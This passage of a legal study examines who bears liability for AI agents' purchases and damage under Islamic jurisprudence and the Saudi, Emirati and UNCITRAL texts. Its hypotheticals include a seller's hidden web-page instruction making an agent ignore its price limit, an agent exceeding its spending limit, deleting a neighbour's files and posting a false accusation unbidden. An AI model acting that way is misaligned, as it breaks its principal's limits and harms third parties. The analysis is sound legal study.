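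The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Smart Contracts* (Resolution 230, 2019) confirmed the earlier ruling and applied it to electronic contracts generally. It defined smart contracts as contracts that run automatically on a blockchain with encrypted currencies, and postponed any decision on them until the Academy had held a specialised symposium and ruled on cryptocurrency. That definition would not cover a purchase in which a shop owner's AI agent orders rice from a website and pays by card. Smart contracts also raise a different problem, because they usually carry out terms the parties have already fixed, whereas an AI agent helps to choose the terms. The council reviewed Resolution 230 before its 2025 resolution on AI, but did not take the question further.

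Legislatures have been more willing to decide. Saudi Arabia's *Electronic Transactions Law* (2007) upholds contracts between automated systems, as Sartawi noted, but when one side is human, that person must know, or be presumed by law to know, that an automated system is making the contract. Abu Yusuf's rule about the child is similar, but it gave the other party a choice, while the Saudi law makes that party's knowledge a condition of contracting this way.

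Article 12 of the Saudi law attributes an electronic record to its originator if he sent it through an automated system "programmed by him to do so on his behalf". This wording suited a company's own ordering system in 2007, but it fits the shop owner badly because the provider did the programming. A court might count his typed order as programming, and probably should, since otherwise the law would uphold the contract without establishing whom it binds.

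The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree Law of 2021 on Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* has broader wording. It covers systems programmed "by or on behalf of the Originator", who can be the person on whose behalf a message is created. The seller may treat the message he receives as the one the originator meant to send, unless he knew or should have known of an error caused by a technical failure in transmission. An order for 420 dinars that arrives exactly as the AI agent wrote it involves no such failure, so the exception does not help the shop owner.

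The UAE's new civil code, the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025), has been in force since 1 June 2026. Its general principles of contract supplement the 2021 law, according to Chambers' *E-Commerce and Digital Contracts in the UAE*. ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026) points out that the code also has free-standing rules on representation, which the 1985 code covered only through the law of agency.

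Under article 142 of the code, a contract that a representative makes in his principal's name and within his powers gives the principal all its rights and obligations. This rule resembles the second half of Majalla article 1461. The code departs from the Majalla, however, when the representative does not disclose his role. The contract then does not affect the principal unless the other party must have known about the representation or did not care with whom he dealt, as is usually the case with an online rice merchant.

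The shop owner could argue that the 420-dinar order does not bind him because it was outside his representative's powers. The seller would answer that there was no representative, only a message that the 2021 law attributes to the shop owner. The seller has the better argument, because under article 141 what counts is the representative's own knowledge and defects of consent, which suggests that a representative is a human being. The shop owner could then try to annul the contract for mistake under article 162, but only if the seller shared the mistake, knew about it or could easily have detected it. That might work if a corner shop appeared to order ten tonnes of rice, but not for a price 20 dinars above a limit the seller never saw.

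The United Nations Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states may choose to enact, is the most explicit about unexpected behavior. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) attributes a system's actions to its user because it views automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Under Article 7, an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to depart from this rule. Earlier United Nations texts were written for parties who programmed or operated their own systems. The Model Law was written for parties who use systems that other companies run and that they can barely control, so it avoids the difficulty with the word "programmed" in Saudi law.

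The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its system does. Under an optional exception in Article 8, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The guide's test for an unexpected action is whether the user would have refused the contract or made it only on fundamentally different terms.

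The order for rice at 420 dinars would probably satisfy neither part of article 8, because the excess is small and the seller did not know the limit. The shop owner would have a good argument that the seller cannot hold him to the order if the AI agent had told the seller during negotiations that it could not go above 400. He would also have a good argument if the seller had hidden an instruction in the seller's web page that made the software ignore its limit, because the guide extends the article to interference by third parties, and a seller who interfered himself plainly knew what he was doing.

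Businesses that trade with each other regularly can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance how to attribute automated orders, as article 7 allows. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms for this kind of trade for the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). A shop owner whose AI agent finds a new supplier every week will seldom have such an agreement with the supplier.

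If article 8 does not protect the shop owner, he keeps the rice and owes 420 dinars under the Model Law. The Model Law does not affect any claim he may have against the provider, which UNCITRAL leaves to other law.

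## Trust and fault: who bears a loss between principal and agent

A purchase can go wrong even when it binds the principal. The rice may spoil before the shop owner collects it, or a thief may take the cash the shop owner gave his nephew to pay for it. If the seller has done nothing wrong, Islamic law puts the loss on the shop owner unless his nephew was at fault.

### Trust holding

An agent holds his principal's property in trust (amana), so he pays for its loss only if he was at fault. Article 1463 of the Majalla treats the goods and money he receives as agent like property left with him for safekeeping. By contrast, a thief or a borrower of money must pay even for an accidental loss.

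Article 771, in Hooper's translation, gives the example of a cup in a china shop. A customer who picks it up without permission and drops it must pay for it. If he had permission, he owes nothing for that cup, although he must pay for any other cups it breaks. But if he asked the price, and the shopkeeper named it and told him to take the cup, he must pay for the cup if he drops it.

If a flood ruins the rice in the nephew's storeroom, the uncle still owes the full price (article 1492). The nephew bears the loss only if he was withholding the rice until his uncle paid. An agent who sells on credit does not have to pay his principal if the buyer never pays (article 1502). An agent who works without a fee does not have to collect the price from the buyer, provided he authorises the principal to collect it, but brokers and auctioneers who work for a fee must collect it themselves (article 1504).

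The appendix to AAOIFI's agency standard, on IslamicMarkets, gives two reasons for this leniency: the agent works for someone else's benefit, and the principal showed confidence in him by choosing him. The second reason is weaker for software. The uncle knows whether his nephew is careful, but he knows very little about an AI agent, and its provider may replace the model after he has chosen the agent.

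### Transgression and negligence

An agent is at fault if he does something he was not allowed to do (ta'addi, transgression) or fails to take proper care (taqsir, negligence). The Majalla illustrates both with shepherds. A shepherd who takes the flock to a pasture his employer had ruled out has transgressed, and he must pay for the animals if they die there (article 608). A shepherd who doesn't fetch a stray is negligent, but he is excused if he would probably have lost the other animals by going after it (article 609).

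A custodian is negligent if he keeps cash or jewels in a stable, or leaves goods in a burning house when he could have carried them out. He is also liable if he mixes the owner's gold coins with his own without permission, so that nobody can tell them apart, and the coins are then lost. But a harmless departure from instructions does not make him liable. If the owner named one room for storage and the custodian used another that was just as safe, he owes nothing for an accident, but he owes compensation if the owner chose a stone room and he used a wooden one (article 784).

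A custodian who commits a transgression can remain liable for later losses even after correcting it. Under article 787, a custodian who spends money entrusted to him and replaces it with his own is still liable if the replacement later disappears through no fault of his. Suppose a provider holds a customer's 400 dinars on trust, spends the money on its own expenses and then pays it back. If hackers later steal it, the provider owes the customer 400 dinars, however good its security was.

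The nephew's fault is harder to judge if he pays 380 dinars in advance to a seller who then vanishes. He has not broken an express order, so a judge would probably ask how careful buyers in that market behave. If everyone pays that seller in advance, the uncle bears the loss. If the seller's website was a week old and the seller asked for the money to be sent to a private account, the nephew was probably negligent.

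For professionals, the list of faults is longer. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Bank Guarantee for Misinvestment of Clients Funds* (2015) deals with banks that manage customers' money as partners in a mudaraba. The transgressions it lists include careless feasibility studies, choosing the wrong method of financing, and failing to take the usual collateral. By analogy, a provider might be at fault for releasing a shopping agent without testing it against fake shops.

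### Whether a fee changes the standard

Under article 777 of the Majalla, an unpaid custodian is liable only for fault or negligence, while a paid custodian must also compensate for losses from avoidable causes, such as theft. But the customer in that article pays for safekeeping, whereas a principal pays an agent to buy or sell. Article 1463 doesn't distinguish between paid and unpaid agents. AAOIFI's standard, on IslamicMarkets, applies the rules of hire to paid agency but still describes the agent as a trustee, with no exception for paid agents.

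Saudi Arabia's *Civil Transactions Law* (2023) explicitly distinguishes paid from unpaid agents. The translation by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers renders wakala as "power of attorney" in the chapter on agency (articles 480 to 505). Under article 487, an unpaid agent must take the care he takes in his own affairs, but no more than a reasonable person would, while a paid agent must take reasonable care. So a nephew who is careless with his own money may have an excuse if he did the errand as a favor, but not if his uncle paid him. Article 486 treats property that an agent receives for his principal as a deposit, and article 497 normally requires him to keep the principal informed and give him an account.

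The standard for unpaid agents makes no sense for software, which has no affairs of its own. If the provider is the agent, a court could look at how the provider runs its own business, but it would first have to decide whether a free service is really unpaid. Under article 498, an agent who normally works for a fee is entitled to the market rate even if the parties never agreed on a fee. A provider that charges users nothing but earns commissions from sellers arguably works for a fee too, and should have to take reasonable care.

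### Whether an agent can guarantee against loss

AAOIFI does not allow an agent to guarantee against loss in the agency contract, because an agent is a trustee, who is liable only for fault, while a guarantor is liable regardless. It also objects that an investment agent who guarantees the capital and a return has in effect borrowed the money at interest. The agent may give a guarantee voluntarily, outside the agency contract, and it still binds him after he stops being the agent.

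The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Qirad or Joint Muḍārabah in Financial Institutions (Investment Accounts)* (2001) similarly holds that a mudaraba manager remains a trustee even if he has pledged in the contract to cover losses, but that a third party may provide a guarantee.

Under these rules, a provider can still promise a refund whenever its software ignores a price limit, if that counts as the provider's own fault, because a trustee can be liable for its own fault. A promise to refund rice ruined by a flood is a guarantee, so the provider should make it in a separate document or leave it to an insurer. The objection about interest has little force here, since the shop owner wants rice and not a return on his money. AAOIFI's other objection still applies, although a user who accepts both documents on the same screen may see little difference between them.

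### Self-dealing

An agent can also harm his principal by profiting from the deal, even if he loses and damages nothing. The Majalla therefore makes some transactions invalid. An agent who is buying may not sell his own goods to his principal (article 1488), and an agent who is selling may not buy the principal's goods for himself (article 1496). He also may not sell to people whose testimony in his favor a court would reject, unless they pay more than the goods are worth (article 1497). If the principal told him to sell to anyone he likes, he may sell to them at the estimated value.

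Under article 1485, an agent sent to buy a particular thing cannot keep it for himself. It belongs to the principal even if the agent tells the seller that he is buying it for himself, unless he says so in the principal's presence or pays more than the principal's limit or, if there was no limit, a grossly excessive price. This rule would stop a provider from buying a particular lot of rice that the shop owner had asked for and reselling it to him at a markup. It would not cover an order for any 100 kilograms of rice, because that is not a specified thing.

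AAOIFI also forbids an agent to act for both sides, following the Hanafi and the predominant Shafi'i view. The rule is meant to stop one person from making both the offer and the acceptance and favoring himself. An agent may deal with his parents or adult children if he shows no favoritism, but he needs the principal's consent to deal with his spouse.

Suppose an AI shopping agent finds one merchant who sells the rice for 380 dinars and another who sells it for 395 and pays the agent's provider 20 dinars per order. The agent chooses the second merchant. It has stayed within the limit of 400 dinars, and 395 may be an ordinary market price, so the shop owner can't complain that it exceeded its mandate.

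The Majalla would probably not help him either, since the provider doesn't own the rice and isn't related to the merchant. If the provider owned the shop, and the law treated the provider as the agent, article 1488 would make the sale invalid. The Saudi law is broader. Under article 491, an agent may not, without authorisation, buy from anyone if the deal would bring the agent a gain or save the agent a loss. A commission of 20 dinars is plainly a gain. Article 495 applies the same rule to sales.

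The shop owner could authorise such purchases, but a general sentence about "partners" in the provider's terms should not count as authorisation. He can hardly judge the arrangement unless he knows which merchants pay and roughly how much. Common-law courts treat this kind of conflict as a question of the agent's loyalty.

These protections depend on the provider being the shop owner's agent. If the AI agent is his tool, the provider is only its supplier. The provider could then run the software for both the buyer and the seller without breaking AAOIFI's rule, because legally each would be acting for themselves. This is a serious disadvantage of the tool theory for users, who cannot easily see why the software preferred one seller.

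### Who has to prove fault

The Majalla presumes that people are free from liability (article 8). If a nephew entrusted with his uncle's money says that thieves took it, the uncle has to prove that the nephew was at fault. If the uncle cannot, the court accepts the nephew's word on oath, although the nephew may bring evidence instead (article 1774). A court cannot put software under oath, and the provider, which has an interest in the outcome, usually holds the AI agent's records.

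Early Muslims had a similar problem with craftsmen, who worked on other people's goods in their own shops. Thaqalayn's *Al-Kāfi*, a tenth-century Twelver collection, contains reports that Ali ibn Abi Talib, the fourth caliph and first Shi'i imam, held fullers (who cleaned cloth), dyers and goldsmiths liable in order to protect people's property. He made an exception for fire, drowning and other overwhelming events. In another report, a fuller who says a customer's garment was stolen has to prove it, but he owes nothing if all his goods were stolen too. A later imam, Ali al-Rida, explained that people do not behave properly unless they are liable.

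The sources disagree about how firm this rule was. In a text on Hadith Unlocked, the eleventh-century scholar al-Bayhaqi quotes al-Shafi'i as saying that hadith scholars did not accept the chain of narrators for Ali's ruling, and that a similar report about the caliph Umar was weaker still. Al-Shafi'i thought it well established that the early jurist Ata' ibn Abi Rabah held neither craftsmen nor hired workers liable. But the judge Shurayh held a cloth fuller liable even though the fuller's own house had burned down. When the fuller protested, Shurayh asked whether he would have given up his wages if the customer's house had burned.

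Tavallai and Haeri (2006), in *Legal Examination of Artisan's Liability in the Early Centuries AH*, trace the doctrine's development to Ali's view and write that later jurists defended the doctrine on grounds such as public interest and juristic preference (istihsan). The rule may therefore be reasonable even if al-Shafi'i was right about the reports.

Islamic finance has moved in the same direction. The Fiqh Academy's 2015 resolution shifted the burden of proof to the bank if there is evidence against its claim that it did nothing wrong. In support, the resolution cited a custom of not taking a manager's word without proof, a strong suspicion that he is not telling the truth, and the need to protect investors' money. *Sharīʿah appraisal on the issue of imposing burden of proof* also concludes that shifting the burden is the stronger view, partly because greed is widespread.

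Some agency contracts go further and make an investment agent pay if he misses the projected profit or cannot return all the capital, unless he proves "beyond doubt" that he was not negligent, according to Islamic Finance News' *Determining a breach by an unrestricted agent*. The Academy requires some evidence against the bank before the burden of proof shifts, and it limits compensation to actual losses, which exclude profit the investor only expected.

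AAOIFI's Standard 23, on agency, does not shift the burden of proof. In November 2016 AAOIFI adopted Standard 56, on the liability of investment managers. It covers investment agents and defines transgression and negligence, according to IslamicMarkets' *AAOIFI Shari’ah Board Adopts New Shari’ah Standards on Gold*.

### Whether the provider is a trustee or a craftsman

The software itself can hardly be a trustee, because article 776 requires a custodian, like an agent, to have a sound mind and discernment.

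The provider can be a trustee if it holds something for the shop owner, such as money he has paid into an account with it. But if the provider may use that money for its own business, the shop owner has probably lent it the money. The Fiqh Academy classifies current accounts at Islamic banks as loans for a similar reason. As a borrower, the provider would owe him the full balance even if thieves had taken the money.

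If the shop owner connects his own bank card, the provider holds neither the money nor the rice. There may then be no trustee, and the shop owner would bear the loss if a seller took the payment and vanished. If he had sent his nephew instead, he could recover the loss only if the nephew had been negligent. It would be odd if he had less protection when he paid for professional software than when he sent his nephew.

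Treating the provider as a craftsman would avoid this result. Like a fuller, it serves many customers for pay, works out of their sight and has most of the evidence. The Majalla's list of people who work for the public includes brokers (article 422), and article 611 makes such workers pay for damage they cause even if they weren't negligent. If the software's acts count as the provider's own, the shop owner wouldn't have to show what the provider should have done differently.

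However, article 611 is one of the rules on things a customer hands over to be worked on, such as cloth for a tailor. Overpaying for rice does not damage anything of that kind. Brokers are often agents as well, and under article 1463 an agent is liable only for fault. In its 2001 resolution, the Fiqh Academy also rejected comparing fund managers to craftsmen who serve the public, and held that they remain trustees. That ruling may apply less strongly to shopping, because a provider that is liable for a mistaken purchase is not guaranteeing a return on capital.

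The provider can also object that it only supplies a tool and does no shopping itself. How convincing this is depends on what it sells. In another of the reports on Thaqalayn, Ali did not hold a bathhouse keeper liable for missing clothes, because the keeper was only a trustee. Presumably his customers had paid for the bath, not for a guard. A general assistant that the user happens to connect to a card is rather like the bathhouse keeper, while a service that advertises that it will do the shopping is more like the fuller.

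Ali's exception for overwhelming events would excuse even a craftsman from paying for a loss caused by a failure of the whole banking network. It probably would not cover a loss caused by a dishonest seller who hides instructions to the AI agent in a web page. Such a trick is closer to theft, since providers know about it and can reduce the risk by asking the user to confirm unusual payments.

Saudi law protects customers less than the old reports do. Under article 467, if the customer's materials perish before delivery for a reason not attributable to the contractor, the customer normally bears that loss and the contractor loses his fee. Calling the provider a contractor would help the shop owner mainly if a court attributed the software's mistakes to even a careful provider.

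Shifting the burden of proof has better modern support than making the provider liable without fault. Suppose the record shows a limit of 400 dinars and a payment of 430. By analogy with the Academy's rule for banks, that is evidence against a provider that denies any fault. The provider would then have to explain the payment, perhaps by showing that the shop owner had raised the limit in a later message. If the provider had deleted the record, a judge would have good reason not to accept its denial.

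## Harm to third parties: when a person answers for an AI agent's damage

An AI agent can also harm someone who has no contract with its user. Suppose a shop owner and the baker next door keep their records in the same online folder. The shop owner tells his AI agent to delete his old invoices, and it also deletes the baker's order book, which costs the baker 2,000 dinars to restore. The baker cannot rely on the rules on mandates and trust holding, because he never appointed the AI agent or entrusted anything to it. He needs another rule that makes the shop owner or the provider pay.

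### Answering for one's own acts

The Qur'an teaches that no soul bears another's burden (6:164), and jurists took the same approach to damages. Under article 89 of the Majalla, in Hooper's translation, the person who does an act is responsible for it, and the person who ordered it is responsible only if he compelled the other to do it. If the nephew breaks a stranger's jars while fetching his uncle's rice, the nephew, not the uncle, pays for them.

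Applied literally to software, this rule would leave the baker with a claim against an AI agent that owns nothing. Article 948 defines compulsion as wrongfully forcing a person through fear, so it would be hard to argue that the shop owner compelled the AI agent by typing an order, even though the agent runs on command.

Classical law made some people pay for harm they had not done. When a man killed somebody by accident, his 'aqila, a group that shared such liabilities, paid the blood money. For most jurists this group was his male relatives on his father's side. Hanafi jurists held that if the killer was a soldier, the group was the soldiers on the same payroll, and they spread the payments over three years. Al-Marghinani explained that a man becomes careless because he relies on his supporters' strength, and that they should have watched him. The group did not pay for intentional killing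 or for damage to property, so it would not have paid for the baker's records.

If a slave injured somebody by accident, Hanafi law let the master either hand over the slave or pay the compensation, so he never had to lose more than the slave. Applied to software, this limit would protect the user far better than the victim.

Hanafi jurists started from a hadith that an injury done by an animal carries no liability. Article 94 of the Majalla repeats this for harm that animals do of their own accord. In another hadith, a camel damaged a garden, and the Prophet ruled that people should guard their gardens by day and their livestock by night. Most jurists outside the Hanafi school therefore make the owner pay for crops that his animals damage at night. Saparwadi and colleagues apply roughly this rule to their "digital animal", but don't mention that the Hanafi rule is more lenient to owners.

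Under Hanafi law, an animal's owner must pay for the damage if he knows that it is eating someone's property and does nothing. He must also pay if he lets loose a bull that gores or a dog that bites after a neighbor has warned him to tie it up (article 929). By analogy, a shop owner who knew that his AI agent had deleted other people's files would be liable if he let it do so again, but probably not for the first deletion.

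### The direct actor and the indirect cause

The Majalla distinguishes the direct actor, who destroys a thing himself, from the indirect cause, a person whose act leads to its destruction in the normal course of events. Someone who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly (article 888).

A direct actor is liable even for accidental damage (articles 92 and 912). A man who slips and falls on a stranger's goods must pay for them, as must a man who destroys another's property believing it is his own.

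A person who causes damage indirectly pays only if he was at fault, but the Majalla describes fault in two ways. Article 93 requires that he acted intentionally, while article 924 requires only that his act was wrongful. A man who digs a well in a public road without permission pays for an animal that falls in, even if he never meant to hurt it, but he owes nothing if the well is on his own land. A hunter whose shot frightens an animal pays only if he fired in order to frighten it (article 923). These examples suggest that a wrongful act is enough by itself and that intent to harm is needed only when the act was otherwise lawful.

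If one man digs a well in the road and another drives a neighbor's animal into it, only the second man pays for the animal (article 90). Article 925 applies the same rule whenever another person's voluntary act destroys the property.

The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree by Law No. (25) of 2025* (2025) keeps this scheme in article 247, with a change that could help victims. A person who indirectly causes harm must pay compensation if he transgressed, if he acted intentionally, or if "the act led to the harm". Read literally, the last condition covers almost every indirect cause, so a court that read it this way would require little or no proof of fault.

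### The deleted files under both answers

If the AI agent is the shop owner's tool, he deleted the baker's order book himself and owes 2,000 dinars under the Majalla. He owes this even though his instruction was clear and he had checked the settings, because a person who destroys another's property by mistake must still pay for it.

If the shop owner is only an indirect cause, the baker has to show that the owner did something wrongful. Letting an AI agent delete anything in a shared folder is rather like digging a well in a public road. If the owner gave the agent access only to his own subfolder, and a software fault let it act outside that subfolder, he would resemble someone who dug a well on his own land, and the baker would have to claim against the provider.

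Any argument by the shop owner that he owes nothing because the AI agent is the direct actor should fail. Article 925 requires the voluntary act of "some other person", and software is not a person. The Majalla also makes a person who opens a stable door pay for the animal that runs away, even though the animal left by itself (article 922).

The rules on animals suggest that the choice between the two answers should depend on how closely the user controlled the agent. A rider whose horse tramples something has destroyed it directly (article 936), but he is not responsible if the horse ignores the bit and he cannot restrain the animal (article 937). A shop owner who approves each deletion is like a rider in control of his horse. If he gives the agent an order and leaves it to work alone, he is probably an indirect cause, since he did not choose the files.

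Under article 931, an owner who puts his animal on someone else's land without permission pays for any damage it does there, even if he is far away. He pays nothing if it breaks in of its own accord. By analogy, a user who sends an AI agent into a system he has no right to enter would be liable for the damage it does there. If the landowner gave permission, the law treats the animal as if it were on its owner's land, and the owner does not have to pay for a kick. Applied to AI agents, this rule would be harsh on a baker who merely clicked "share" and had his files deleted by his neighbor's agent, so a court should ask whether he agreed to let software delete files or only to let his neighbor store files.

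The provider is also an indirect cause, because it made the software available. Releasing software is lawful, so the baker would have to find some wrong in the way the provider did it. Under Article 928, the owner of a wall that falls on somebody's property pays only if somebody entitled to do so had warned him that it might collapse, and he had had time to knock it down. By the same reasoning, a provider would be liable if it had received reports of the fault and had time to correct it. If a wall threatens a neighbor's house, the warning has to come from somebody who lives there, but anyone may give it if the wall threatens a public road. For software that thousands of people use, a report from any of them should probably be enough.

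Under the indirect-cause answer, the baker bears the loss if neither the shop owner nor the provider acted wrongfully. Hanafi jurists accepted this result for animals, but a modern legislature may not want it for AI agents.

### A false complaint about a supplier

Suppose the AI agent confuses two merchants and falsely writes on a trade forum, in the shop's name, that one of them sells rice full of weevils. Several of that merchant's customers cancel their orders. The Majalla's rules on destruction do not fit this case well, because they protect property and the merchant has lost reputation and expected profit. The loss was also indirect, since it came through his customers' decisions to cancel.

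Article 254 of the new United Arab Emirates code treats an attack on a person's reputation or financial standing as a moral harm for which that person can claim. Article 255 also lets the person claim lost profit if it is a natural consequence of the harmful act.

The case for treating the shop owner as the direct actor is stronger here than with the files, because he let the AI agent post in the shop's name and readers of the forum take the accusation as his own statement. If a court treated him as an indirect cause, the merchant could argue that he acted wrongfully by letting software publish unchecked accusations. The shop owner would have a better defense if he had told the AI agent only to draft complaints and it had posted one anyway.

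### Benefit and liability

Saparwadi and colleagues try to fill the gap left by the rules on fault with the maxim al-kharaj bi-l-daman, which links the benefit of a thing to liability for it. They conclude that a developer who sells an AI system, a platform owner who leases it and a person who uses it for business must all bear responsibility for losses it causes. A companion maxim, al-ghurm bi-l-ghunm, puts the burden of a thing on whoever gains from it. If these maxims create strict liability (liability without fault), the baker can claim even if everybody was careful.

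The first maxim comes from a hadith about a man who bought a slave, put him to work, and later returned him because of a defect. The seller wanted payment for the work, but the Prophet refused because the buyer had borne the risk in the meantime. Article 85 of the Majalla applies the same reasoning to a defective animal. The seller cannot charge for its use, since the buyer would have borne the loss if it had died before he returned it.

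In its original setting, the maxim concerns the risk that the thing itself will perish, not damage it does to strangers. The buyer keeps the profit because he carried that risk. The English translation of article 69 of the new United Arab Emirates code likewise bases the right to keep a profit on bearing the risk of loss. Saparwadi and colleagues reverse this reasoning and derive liability from benefit.

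Al-ghurm bi-l-ghunm suits their argument better because it bases the burden on the gain. Under article 87 of the Majalla, a person who enjoys a thing must accept its disadvantages. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree Law Concerning the Issuance of the Civil Transactions Law* (1985), which the new code replaced, had a similar rule in article 67. But jurists usually apply this maxim to the costs of property, such as when the owners of a building split repair costs according to their shares.

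Hanafi jurists did not infer strict liability to third parties from either maxim. Under their rule, a farmer who gets milk from a cow owes nothing if she wanders, without his knowledge, into a neighbor's garden and eats the vegetables. Benefiting from the cow is therefore not enough to make him liable.

A supporter of strict liability could reply that farmers know about cows and can build fences, whereas the baker could not have anticipated the AI agent. This is a good reason for a legislature to change the rule but a weaker basis for a court judgment, especially since the Majalla's drafting commission warned judges not to rely on maxims alone.

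The maxims also do not determine how the user and the provider should divide the loss. Article 88 makes burden proportionate to benefit. If the AI agent saves the shop owner 90 dinars a month and earns its provider 10, the shop owner would bear 1,800 of the baker's 2,000 dinars and the provider 200, even if only the provider could have corrected the fault. Saparwadi and colleagues avoid this result by placing primary liability on whoever has the most control over the system. This is sensible, but it bases liability on control, so the maxim adds little.

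They also invoke the liability of ownership (daman al-milkiyya), under which an owner bears the risks inherent in his property. This argument has the same difficulty, because a risk to property differs from a risk that the property poses to others. Providers also usually keep ownership of their software, so the argument would make the provider pay rather than the user.

### The Saudi and Emirati codes

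The UAE Ministry of Justice (2026) has confirmed that the new Emirati code is in force, but the code does not apply to events before June 2026, so a deletion in May 2026 would still fall under the 1985 code. ATB Legal explains that the old code let judges decide whether to hold a superior liable for a subordinate's harmful act, while the new code requires them to.

Both countries' codes apply their rules on harmful acts to natural and legal persons, so an AI agent cannot itself be the wrongdoer. Article 120 of the Saudi code bases liability for personal acts on fault (translation by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers). A shop owner who took all reasonable care would probably owe nothing under that article, even if a classical jurist would have called him the direct actor.

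Both codes also make some people pay for harm done by others. Someone with a duty to supervise a child or a person with a mental or physical impairment must pay for harm done by the person in his care, unless he supervised with proper care or could not have prevented the harm. A superior must pay for harm that a subordinate does in the course of his work, or because of it, if the superior has actual authority to supervise and direct him. The superior can then recover what he paid from the subordinate.

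A shop owner directs his AI agent, but it is hard to call the agent his subordinate. Saudi article 129 requires a fault by the subordinate, and software cannot be at fault in the legal sense. Emirati article 266 does not mention fault. However, it is an exception to the rule in article 251 that an act is attributed to the person who did it, not the person who ordered it, and article 32 of the same code forbids courts to extend exceptions by analogy. The baker could use article 266 more easily against the provider if one of its engineers had carelessly caused the malfunction.

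The rules on things are more promising. Under Saudi article 132, the custodian of a thing that needs special care pays for the harm it causes unless he proves a cause beyond his control. The baker would not have to prove fault. Article 19 recognises non-material things as objects of financial rights, which supports the argument that software can be a "thing". Whether an AI agent needs special care probably depends on what it can do. One that can delete files or publish accusations is more dangerous than one that only compares prices. Article 132 also covers things that need special care under a legal provision, so a Saudi regulation could settle the question for AI agents.

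Emirati article 271 similarly covers things that need special care, as well as "mechanical machinery", and excuses only harm that nobody could have prevented. It would clearly cover an AI agent that steers a delivery cart if the cart hit someone. Article 268 only defines the guardian of a thing, as the person with actual control, and presumes that he is the owner. ATB Legal describes it as a new and important rule of liability, but the baker still needs article 271 to make the guardian pay.

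It is harder to say who that guardian is. The provider owns the software and can change how it behaves, so the provider is presumed to be the guardian. The provider could answer that the shop owner chose the folder, gave the order and could have stopped the AI agent. Saudi law has the same presumption and the same test of actual authority (article 134). The shop owner controls the AI agent's access and the provider controls its behavior, so a court might ask whether the accident came from the access or the behavior.

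If both are responsible, Saudi article 127 lets the baker claim the full 2,000 dinars from either. Under Emirati article 253, each normally pays only his share, although the court may make them jointly liable. If the court divides the loss equally and the provider is bankrupt, the baker recovers 1,000 dinars in the Emirates and 2,000 in Saudi Arabia. In both countries the court may award him less if he contributed to the loss, perhaps by keeping no backup.

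In the Emirates, the provider cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability for harmful acts, because article 257 makes such exclusions void. The article does permit parties to agree to greater liability than the law imposes (Harding, 2026, *The 2026 UAE Civil Code*).

### Guarantees and a common fund

For losses that involve several parties, Saparwadi and colleagues propose combining kafala, a guarantee of somebody else's debt, with takaful, cooperative insurance in which participants pay into a shared fund. In a tiered arrangement, the shop owner could owe the debt, the provider could guarantee it, and the fund could pay whatever the baker was unable to collect from them.

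The guarantee would help if the shop owner were liable but could not pay, but not if he owed nothing, because a guarantor takes on an existing debtor's obligation. The provider also could not guarantee the AI agent's own debt, since the agent has no dhimma to hold one.

An ordinary guarantee would also be slow for a stranger to enforce in the Emirates. According to ATB Legal, the new code normally requires a creditor to exhaust the debtor's assets before enforcing against the guarantor's. The creditor must also sue both within six months of the debt falling due, or the guarantor is released. A provider could protect strangers better by accepting joint liability with the user, so that they need not exhaust the user's assets first, or by promising to compensate them regardless of fault, as article 257 appears to allow.

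The fund is the more useful part of the proposal, because it could pay even when nobody was at fault. It resembles the 'aqila, which also spread the cost of accidents over a group, but a fund for deleted files would cover property, which the 'aqila did not. If 10,000 users joined and their AI agents caused 20 losses of 2,000 dinars each year, each user would contribute 4 dinars annually, plus a share of the cost of running the fund.

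Emirati law now has a framework for takaful, but it treats the participants as the insured, and the baker is not a participant, so the fund's rules would have to let outsiders claim directly. Membership should probably be compulsory, since careless users have the least reason to join. Contributions should depend on what an AI agent may do, so that a user pays more if the agent can delete files than if it can only read them.

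Al-Marghinani's explanation of the 'aqila suggests another condition, which is that the fund should be able to recover its payments from a provider that ignored a known fault. He expected the members of the 'aqila to watch the person they paid for, but thousands of shop owners cannot inspect the software they share. The provider can, and without this condition the users would pay for its carelessness.

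## Sub-agents, joint agents and dismissal

AI agents often split a large job among other agents that they start, so when a shop owner tells an AI agent to buy rice, one he has never heard of might place the order. Classical jurists faced the same problem when a nephew sent a friend to market instead of going himself.

### Appointing a sub-agent

Under article 1466 of the Majalla, an agent may not appoint another agent to do his task unless the principal has authorised this or told him to act as he thinks fit. Al-Marghinani explained in the Hidaya that the principal relied on this agent's judgment, and people's judgments differ.

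He applied that reasoning flexibly. If the nephew sends a friend without permission but is present when the friend makes the bargain, the purchase is valid because the nephew's judgment went into it. It is also valid if the nephew approves it when he hears of it, or if he fixed the price beforehand, since the price is the main thing that requires judgment.

Other schools let an agent delegate without permission when he can't reasonably do the work himself. Al-Nawawi's Shafi'i manual allows it if the agent lacks the skill or the work is beneath a person of his standing. If there is too much work, he may delegate only the part he cannot manage. Khalil gives similar exceptions for Maliki law. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama would let an overloaded agent delegate the whole job. The idea is that a principal who gives an agent work beneath his standing expects him to hire someone else to do it.

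Software has no social standing to protect and seldom runs out of time, so these exceptions would rarely apply to an AI agent. They might apply if a supplier accepted orders only through its own AI agent, or if the shop owner wanted quotes from 3,000 suppliers by noon.

When an agent validly appoints a second one, the second is the principal's agent, not the first agent's. He keeps his position if the principal removes the first agent or the first agent dies (article 1466), but the principal's death discharges him (article 1528). Khalil also says the second agent stays when the first is dismissed. AAOIFI's standard, on IslamicMarkets, has the same rule and adds that the principal can dismiss the second agent directly.

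In Twelver law, the second agent's position depends on how the principal worded his permission to appoint one. According to *Islamic Laws*, a manual of the jurist Ali al-Sistani's rulings, if the principal said "Appoint an agent for me", the first agent cannot dismiss the second, who stays on if the first dies or loses his position. But if the principal let the first agent appoint an agent of his own, either the principal or the first agent can dismiss the second, whose authority ends when the first agent's does. Al-Nawawi makes much the same distinction.

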